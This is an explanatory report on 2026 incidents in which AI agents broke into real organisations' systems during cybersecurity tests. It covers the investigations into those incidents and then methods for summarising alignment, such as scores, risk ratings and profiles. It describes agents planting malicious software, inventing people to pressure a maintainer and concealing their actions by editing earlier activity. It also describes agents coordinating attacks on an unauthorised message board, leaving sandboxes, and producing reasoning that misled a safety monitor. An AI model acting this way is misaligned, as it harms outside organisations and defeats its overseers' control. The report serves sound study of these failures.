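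Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5, yet Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because it was less certain after the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not because of the audit.

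## Incident reports: unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests in 2026

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during four capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking skill. These incidents made Anthropic less sure of its risk assessment. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a fictional company's network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Testers switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, because they want to see the model's maximum performance.

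### Four incidents, seven runs

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, noticed until Anthropic searched its records in July. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), each run involved one copy of a model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

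| Model | Runs | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name, and took its users' data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account | In that run, the model lost access |
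| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its assigned target, attacked neighbouring systems and got into one that belonged to an unrelated company | The model recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | The model used up its text allowance |

In two of these cases, the permitted route to the flag had disappeared. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It realised that the task was impossible and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times.

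Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal other than the flag, worked with other agents or hid what they were doing. The models also broke no explicit rule about the internet, because "you have no internet access" was a false statement of fact, not a prohibition. PropensityBench's instructions, by contrast, forbade the dangerous tool by name. The cybersecurity exercises tested whether a model would work out for itself that strangers' systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase such boundaries as instructions and to check beforehand that each exercise has a permitted solution.

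The incidents show less about ordinary products because the filters were missing. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5's filters on the three incidents it studied in depth and found that the filters would have blocked all three. This is less reassuring for the partner organisations that use Mythos 5, which runs without these filters.

### Two other incidents that summer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the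 agent tried to conceal what it had done by editing its earlier activity to look harmless.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

In the third case, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, set up an unauthorised message board and worked together to break into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face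 production servers, and that Meta has also reported its models hacking real systems during testing.

Here too, the trouble was concentrated in tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They carried on because they thought the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

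### Tiny rates and large ones

Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. The search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident was found among them in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

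The table compares these results with rates from AISI's test and from a simulation that Anthropic built afterwards. The AISI rates include the count of Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Behaviour counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, first search | 6 of 141,006 runs | About 4 in 100,000 |
| Unauthorised access, wider search | 7 of about 481 million transcripts | About 1.5 in 100 million |
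| Actions outside AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs | 3% |
| Actions outside AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |
| Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 | 150 runs | 82% |

The number of bad runs rises from six to seven between the first two rows, but the rate falls by a factor of nearly 3,000. The rate falls because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a model had little or no opportunity to attack anyone, not because the models behaved better.

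Even the 141,006 runs are a poor denominator for judging how models behave when the permitted route fails. In an invented example, 20 of those runs combine open internet access, a flag that the model can't reach and mixed signals about whether the surroundings are real. Models break into real systems in six of these runs and in none of the others. That is 30 per cent of the runs with these conditions, but only about 4 in 100,000 overall because the conditions are rare. Anthropic has not published the true number of such runs, so readers can't calculate the conditional rate for the real exercises.

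AISI's 21 per cent is closer to a conditional rate, but it is uncertain because it comes from 43 runs. The 95 per cent interval would be about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

An average alignment rating usually resembles the overall rate, so a dangerous but unusual situation hardly affects it.

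### Recreating the exercise

Anthropic built simulated exercises to measure the behaviour in more than seven runs. A model could solve these exercises only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted harmful software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A separate set of simulations used ordinary software, data and infrastructure tasks that a model could complete only by leaving its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs.

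| Model | Severely harmful action in the recreated exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On the sandbox tasks, both did better than all the older models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 higher. The models' ranking depends on the situation, and differs even between two tests that both make the permitted task impossible.

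None of these models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic suspects that this kind of training is the main reason its models differ on the sandbox tasks, but has not confirmed this.

The 82 per cent is probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because the investigator model that ran the simulation was trying to bring out misconduct. In 76 per cent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24 per cent, it treated the computer systems as real but described the people or organisations it encountered as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, which makes it harder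 to tell what the models would do to real people.

AISI ran its own simulated replications. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

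This recommendation is sensible, because a model that will harm anyone it takes to be fictional is safe only if it correctly judges what is fictional, and Mythos 5 misjudged this on the real internet. But an unconvincing simulation can still inflate the rate. The 82 per cent figure is good evidence that Mythos 5 has this tendency, and more strongly than the other Claude models, though it does not predict the rate in real exercises.

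### Changing the evidence and running the model again

A transcript shows what a model did once, so Anthropic used a method called resampling to find out what influenced the model's decision. It cut the incident transcripts at chosen points, edited what the model had just seen and had it continue many times. If signs that the setting was real made a model stop, its mistake about the setting would explain much of the attack.

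For Mythos 5, the researchers generated continuations from a point just before it committed to publishing the harmful software. When they added more signs that the setting was real, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of continuations, much the same as before. Only telling it unmistakably that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of continuations.

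Reminders of the exercise's limits worked better, but the effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. In its reasoning, the model already described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It interacted with the company's systems in 69 per cent of continuations, and still did so in 67 per cent when a record was added showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of which involved only reading, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed these effects.

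The internal research model stopped on its own in the original run. When Anthropic reran it from that point and allowed up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of continuations. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same considerations determined its choice each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

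Giving the research model a way to end a broken task made a large difference. Researchers told the model it could stop without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When it had just discovered that its target was gone, it took this option every time, within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked for the same option and found that it didn't work.

All these percentages depend on where the researchers cut the transcript. They chose transcripts in which something had already gone wrong, so a model may partly be continuing the misconduct it has just read. Another Claude model simulated the results of longer continuations, and AI graders classified the outcomes. The comparisons between edits are more reliable than the percentages because both versions share most of these problems.

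### Biased reasoning, recklessness and a revised account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic also found some cause for optimism in the newest of the three models, which had stopped once it recognised a real company. The 5.5 per cent result suggests that the model stopped largely by luck.

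By September, Anthropic had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It had also concluded that the models' behaviour showed two forms of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had reported milder examples of both before, including reckless actions by Mythos Preview.

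The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real at only about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies didn't know that the tester had ruled out internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

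That explanation doesn't fit what happened as the run went on. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the software, after seeing much more evidence that the setting was real, the figure was close to zero. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27 per cent against 13) when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found weak evidence of unstated doubts, but the company considers it inconclusive.

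Opus 4.7 is the clearer case of recklessness. It attacked a company it had described as real, and it raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of continuations. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. The search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude as a reviewer. It found the Mythos 5 incident again, but Anthropic already knew about that incident, so the result is limited evidence that the search would catch an unknown case with equally persuasive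 reasoning.

### Why the audit gave no warning

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its standard audit now includes such exercises.

Adding one scenario would have barely changed the overall score. If Anthropic had added the recreated exercise to the roughly 1,450 scenarios in its audit of Mythos 5, and the model had scored 10, the worst score, in 82 per cent of its runs and 1 in the rest, its average would have been only about 0.005 higher than if it had behaved perfectly in that scenario. The failure would have been clear only from the scenario's own result.

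Anthropic had already weighed a small difference in overall alignment results when choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The training for the other left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs.

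The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. In a later experiment, it gave a broader set of such tasks to a copy of the model from midway through training. It then ran a stress test of 12 scenarios chosen to bring out biased reasoning, scored on a 10-point scale where higher is worse. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The broad tests had not shown this difference clearly enough to change the decision.

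### Independent investigations

Most of what is known about the four Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, ran the tests and chose which transcripts to study. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations.

Outside investigators have so far reported more about the OpenAI incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, found that the agents used the unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators therefore examined one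 week of the nearly ten in OpenAI's timeline, which runs from the first message on 12 May to the discovery of the activity on 19 July.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. In October, METR published a separate, fairly light review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based solely on the company's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. METR does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation of the four incidents by early December 2026.

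## Scores, grades and profiles: how alignment is summarised

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, and few people choosing an AI model will read a report that long for every model they consider. They need a summary, which could be a score, a grade, a risk label or a short table of separate measurements.

### The case for a single score

A single score lets a buyer rank two dozen models in a minute. It also lets a developer make a promise that outsiders can check, such as that the next model will score at least as well as the last one. A promise to do well on 37 separate behaviours is harder to check, because people can argue later about which ones mattered.

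Pooling results also reduces noise. Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 models and found statistically significant differences in overall score between 216 of the 276 possible pairs. The test has 904 scenarios, but only 75 cover robustness to attacks. If scores vary as much across those 75 scenarios as across the full set, the margin of error for robustness alone is about three and a half times as wide as for the overall score.

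These advantages matter little if the score combines unrelated things. Ranking people by the average of their height and their French marks, for example, would not help anyone choose a translator. A single alignment score is easier to defend if models that behave well in one respect also tend to behave well in others.

### Do good behaviours go together?

Psychologists ask the same question about intelligence. Pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in French, and factor analysis measures how far one underlying dimension could account for such patterns. In the version that Petrova and Burden used, principal component analysis, the researcher finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, that combination captures this share of the variation:

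Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 37 unrelated tests, the share would be 1/37, or less than 3 per cent. If they all correlated at 0.54, it would be 55 per cent.

Petrova and Burden applied this method to the models' scores on 37 behaviours, after removing 27 scenarios on which every model had scored the same. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3 per cent of the correlations were positive. The first component captured 60.2 per cent of the variation and the second only 7.8 per cent. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in intelligence research.

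The factor represents some behaviours much better than others. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the squared loading is the share of the behaviour's variation that the factor captures.

| Behaviour | Loading | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Refusing to produce harmful content | 0.663 | 44% |
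| Accepting valid corrections | 0.468 | 22% |
| Behaving properly when aware of a test | 0.365 | 13% |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 0.232 | 5% |
| Responding properly to shutdown | −0.113 | 1% |

The last four behaviours matter a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of a model, but the general factor reflects them only weakly. One harmless reason is that nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on accepting corrections, behaving properly when aware of a test and not underperforming on purpose, which left little variation for the factor to capture.

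The negative loading for shutdown is a correlation of −0.113 across 24 models, which is too close to zero to support a conclusion in either direction. Petrova and Burden read it as a sign that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But a model gets 5 under their scoring guide for supporting a kill switch and 1 for arguing against it, so a negative loading would mean that models that did better elsewhere did slightly worse on shutdown.

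Twenty-four models are enough to show one strong common dimension in these scores. Petrova and Burden compared their result with random data of the same size, in which the first component would rarely capture more than about 14 per cent of the variation, far below the 60.2 per cent they observed. But because noise alone can produce a component of about 14 per cent, a real but modest second dimension could easily go unnoticed. Individual correlations are also imprecise. With 24 models, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.77.

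Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have too few models for the standard checks and that the structure may not be stable. They also report a score of 0.978 out of 1 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency. But alpha rises with the number of items, so 37 behaviours with an average correlation of only 0.2 would still score 0.90.

The behaviours could also rise and fall together without sharing a single underlying trait. Some of them overlap, such as "deception" and "strategic deception", which correlate at 0.932. The models come from only nine developers, and a developer that invests heavily in one kind of safety training probably invests in others. The closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and the open ones 3.41, a gap that would by itself make many behaviours correlate. Petrova and Burden say they cannot tell a unified trait from the effects of similar training with their data.

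The distinction matters because a correlation produced by training can disappear when the training changes. For example, Anthropic left some tasks out of Mythos 5's training, which seems to have affected its conduct in cybersecurity tests far more than its broad alignment results.

### What a ranking leaves out

A factor score ranks the tested models against one another. If every model became half a point worse on every behaviour, all the correlations, loadings and rankings would stay the same. A factor score therefore can't show whether even the best model is safe enough for a particular job.

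Average scores and pass rates measure an absolute level, but that level depends on the judge. Petrova and Burden had three judge models score the same 450 or so transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, although the two judges' scores correlated at 0.77. A model could therefore lose many of its passes under a stricter judge while keeping its place in the ranking.

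An overall score can also hide a common failure. GPT-4o ranked twelfth of the 24 models with an average of 3.69, but scored 1.67 on protecting users' private information. Privacy protection has a high loading (0.809), so a model can score far below its average even on a behaviour that generally follows the factor.

The test has about 24 scenarios per behaviour, which is too few to rule out rare failures. By the calculation used earlier for tests without failures, a model that passed all 24 could still fail in up to about 12 per cent of similar scenarios. The general factor doesn't make up for this, because correlations between common lapses are not evidence about failures that no model showed.

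Petrova and Burden suggest that a general score might help predict how a model will do on untested behaviours, and that future tests could save money by measuring only a few well-chosen ones. Both ideas are reasonable for common failures in similar conversations, but the evidence from agents is less encouraging. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's broad audit, but took severely harmful actions about twice as often in the recreated cybersecurity exercise. A short list of behaviours would also become less representative once developers started training for it.

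### Does the score only measure capability?

An alignment score might rise from one model to the next merely because the newer model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind the MASK honesty test, found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Developers could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. However, scores on MACHIAVELLI, a test of unethical behaviour in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability.

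Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks. Across the 19 models with scores on both, the correlation was 0.72. Its square is 0.52, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in alignment scores. This estimate is rough because the sample is small. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so capability could account for between 16 and 78 per cent of the variation.

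Good conduct requires skill in some scenarios, which helps explain this relationship. In the business-plan scenario described earlier, the company spends $150 to win each customer, who then pays $30 a month for about two months, so it loses $90 per customer. A model has to work this out to stand by its criticism when the user claims to be an experienced founder. But the correlation could also arise because well-funded developers tend to build more capable models and do more safety training.

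PropensityBench, by contrast, gives agents a choice between a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to choose the forbidden tool. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score under pressure and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, though both were among the strongest models of their time. The benchmark's design partly explains the decoupling, because greater skill gives an agent no advantage with either tool. A moderate correlation would also be hard to rule out with only 12 models.

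On MASK, which separates lying from being wrong, larger models were no more honest and may have been less honest. The correlation between alignment scores and capability therefore depends on the test. It tends to be positive when good conduct requires the model to detect a problem, and weak or negative when the model already has the right answer and only has to act on it.

If better understanding helps a model to behave well, a valid alignment test should correlate with capability. It would then be a mistake to credit alignment work with the whole of an improvement in the score. With a correlation of 0.72, a model whose capability is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.72 standard deviations above average on alignment. A developer that reports a gain of that size has shown that its model behaves better on the test, but not that its safety training achieved more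 than usual.

Reporting capability separately prevents a gain in skill, which can also make failures more harmful, from appearing only as good news.

### A grade and a list of risk sources

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate that gives grades instead of scores. It tests a system with prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and counts the responses that break the benchmark's rules. The grades run from Poor to Excellent. An Excellent system breaks the rules in fewer than 0.1 per cent of its responses. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system, so a Good system has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference.

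A five-grade scale is easy to understand and doesn't suggest that tiny differences matter. But two systems with the same Good grade can differ threefold in how often they fail. The grades also describe responses to hazardous prompts, which make up a small share of most systems' use. A customer therefore can't use a grade to estimate how many failures to expect without knowing how often its users send such prompts.

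MLCommons has also measured how safety scores change under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safety training. In the first version of this test, released in October 2025, the scores of 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Publishing the scores with and without jailbreaks shows a weakness that averaging them would hide. But the drop only measures resistance to malicious users, and doesn't show whether an agent will take a forbidden shortcut to meet an honest user's deadline.

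The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to consider several sources of risk, but it doesn't produce a grade. It lists capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, separately from propensities, such as a tendency to deceive or to resist changes to the model's goals. A third group covers a model's circumstances, including its access to tools, the number of people using it and the human oversight it receives. The list doesn't specify how to measure or weight each source, but it would at least prevent a good result on propensities from replacing an assessment of capabilities and circumstances.

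### What Anthropic's risk label describes

Anthropic summarises the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in a short phrase. In February 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview kept the "very low" rating but said the risk was higher than before. The system card for Mythos 5 said "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low".

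The change reflected Anthropic's greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company thought its arguments still supported a rating of "very low".

Raising the rating for this reason is sensible. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if a safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of the argument should estimate the overall risk at about 1 in 9,000. If her confidence falls to 90 per cent, her estimate should rise to about 1 in 1,000, although the argument itself hasn't changed. A reader can't tell from the new rating alone whether the models have become more dangerous or the company has become less sure, but could tell from an estimate with a range.

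The rating is also not a verdict on a model's character. According to thezvi, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. The company divides the main part of this risk into three types and estimates each one as a product:

Risk = Σ (probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented)

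The first type is misalignment the company already knows about. The second is unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning it occurs in a wide range of situations and would probably show up in training or testing. The third is unknown, severe misalignment that depends on a context narrow enough for tests to miss.

The last term in the formula describes Anthropic's precautions. If better monitoring raised the share of harm prevented from 90 to 99 per cent, the risk would fall to a tenth of its previous level without any change in the model. Another company that used the same model without monitoring would face a different risk.

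The report supports its rating with eight claims, and only some of them concern how the models behave.

| Claim in the August report | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Conduct and severity |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Conduct |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Conduct in unusual situations, and severity |
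| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | The analysis itself |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | People who might tamper with a model |

According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false, because a model that could hide its reasoning and actions might also pass the audits and evade the monitoring. Thezvi finds the claims about safeguards less convincing than the company does, partly because Anthropic was slow to notice the cybersecurity incidents. The objection is fair, since a rating that counts monitoring as a safeguard needs evidence that the monitoring works, just as a claim about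 conduct needs evidence.

Claim 7 is also weak. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code to help future models, or copying itself out of the company. Thezvi argues that having an answer to each one provides little information about dangers nobody listed.

The rating doesn't cover smaller harms either. Thezvi notes that this part of the report leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. A company whose agent keeps deleting the wrong files would learn nothing about that problem from a "low" rating.

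Even comparing the rating with the previous one takes some care. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* compares August's "low" with February's "very low", but Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) calls the threat "sabotage", while the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The models had also changed. The August assessment concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which employees use heavily. This follows from the purpose of the reports, which a February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) introduced to "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

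Anthropic's leaders and regulators need to know whether the company's present use of its models could lead to a catastrophe, and the rating is suited to that question. A hospital choosing an agent to handle patient records has a different question and would need to assess its own tasks and safeguards.

### A profile for one decision

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 came close to a more useful format. Alongside the overall rating, its summary table had separate entries for how employees used the model, what was known about its goals and ability to deceive, and which safeguards were in place. These entries were descriptions, which a profile would replace with measurements wherever possible.

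The profile below is for the improved coding agent from the first section. The agent's company is deciding whether to connect it to the customer database. The figures are invented. The company tested the agent on a copy of the database, with the usual safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the agent's own conduct.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Average conduct | Kept the rule against using other people's keys in 9,979 of 10,000 ordinary sessions |
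| Conduct with a missing permission, a deadline and a key within reach | Broke the rule in 20 of 500 sessions (4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 6%) |
| Conduct when a user falsely claims to have permission | Broke the rule in 3 of 300 sessions (1%) |
| Severe failures, meaning the exposure or loss of more than 1,000 customers' records | None in 3,000 varied database sessions, so the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000 |
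| Capability in the same domain | When told to misuse a stolen key, copied the whole customer table in 17 of 20 tests, with ten tries at each |
| Expected exposure | 2,000 database sessions a month, about 100 of them with a missing permission, a deadline and a key within reach |
| Safeguards | The agent can't delete records, and a person must approve any export of more than 100. This check stopped 49 of 50 staged exports |
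| Known gaps | No sessions longer than four hours and no work taken over from other agents. The agent mentioned a possible test in 12% of staged sessions |

The company can use these entries to forecast violations. With a violation rate of 4 per cent, one hundred sessions a month under that kind of pressure would produce about four violations. Removing keys from files the agent can read should prevent most of them and would cost less than further training.

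The "none in 3,000" entry for severe failures is less reassuring than it sounds, because an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 means that the test can't rule out two a month. The capability entry shows that the agent has the skill to cause a severe failure, so the company can't assume that an attempt would be unsuccessful.

The export check would reduce the risk, but how well it works is also uncertain. If it misses 2 per cent of harmful exports, as it did in the staged tests, two attempts a month would lead to about one exposure every two years. With only 50 tests, however, the true miss rate could be as high as about 9 per cent, or roughly one exposure every five or six months. Staging another 450 exports without a further miss would lower this upper limit to about 1 per cent, or one exposure in about four years. Staging these exports is much easier than running enough agent sessions to show that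 severe failures are that rare.

The profile also points to a problem that an overall conduct score of 99.8 per cent would not have revealed. An agent could export 99 records at a time and never trigger the check, so the company should test repeated small exports before relying on it.

Each entry needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. "Broke the rule under pressure in 4 per cent of sessions" means little unless readers know what the pressure was, how many sessions there were and whether the testers adjusted the scenario until the agent failed. The capability entry must also be recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability. A developer whose tests are too easy should say so in the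 profile instead of reporting a near-perfect result as the model's limit.

### Harder to compare, easier to pick from

Profiles often don't produce a ranking. Suppose a rival agent breaks the rule in only 1 per cent of sessions with a missing permission, a deadline and a key within reach, but in 6 per cent of sessions in which a user falsely claims to have permission. The rival is better than the first agent on one measure and worse on the other.

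A simple average favours the first agent, with 2.5 per cent against 3.5 for the rival. But the rival is the better choice for the software company, which expects 100 sessions of the first kind each month and perhaps 10 of the second. With that mix, the first agent would break the rule about four times a month and the rival fewer than two. The first agent is the better choice for a public service with 20 sessions of the first kind and 200 of the second, where it would break the rule about three times and the rival about 12.

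Profiles are therefore hard to compare partly because there is real disagreement about which agent is better for whom. Buyers can still calculate a single number from a profile, using their own exposure and view of how serious each failure is, but they can't recover the conditional rates from an average. Many buyers won't know how often their staff will put an agent under pressure, so this won't help them. Standard exposure profiles for common uses, such as customer service or software maintenance, would give them a starting point.

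The second objection is that a developer can advertise whichever entry looks best. In Petrova and Burden's test, even the lowest-ranked model, Mistral Large 3, averaged 3.84 on accepting human oversight. The top-ranked model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored a perfect 5 on protecting private information but 3.36 on resisting attacks that insert words into its own reply. Chance differences also make selective reporting easier. Comparing two equally good models on 37 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false difference, gives an 85 per cent chance of at least one. The measures in Petrova and Burden's test are correlated, so the chance would be lower there, but a developer would still have many results to choose from.

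A single score doesn't prevent this kind of selection. The developer can choose the scenarios, their weights and the judge before calculating it, and readers may never learn what other choices would have shown. In a profile, readers can spot a missing entry if they know which entries to expect. An outside body should therefore fix the list before testing starts, and developers should have to fill in every entry, even if only with "not tested".

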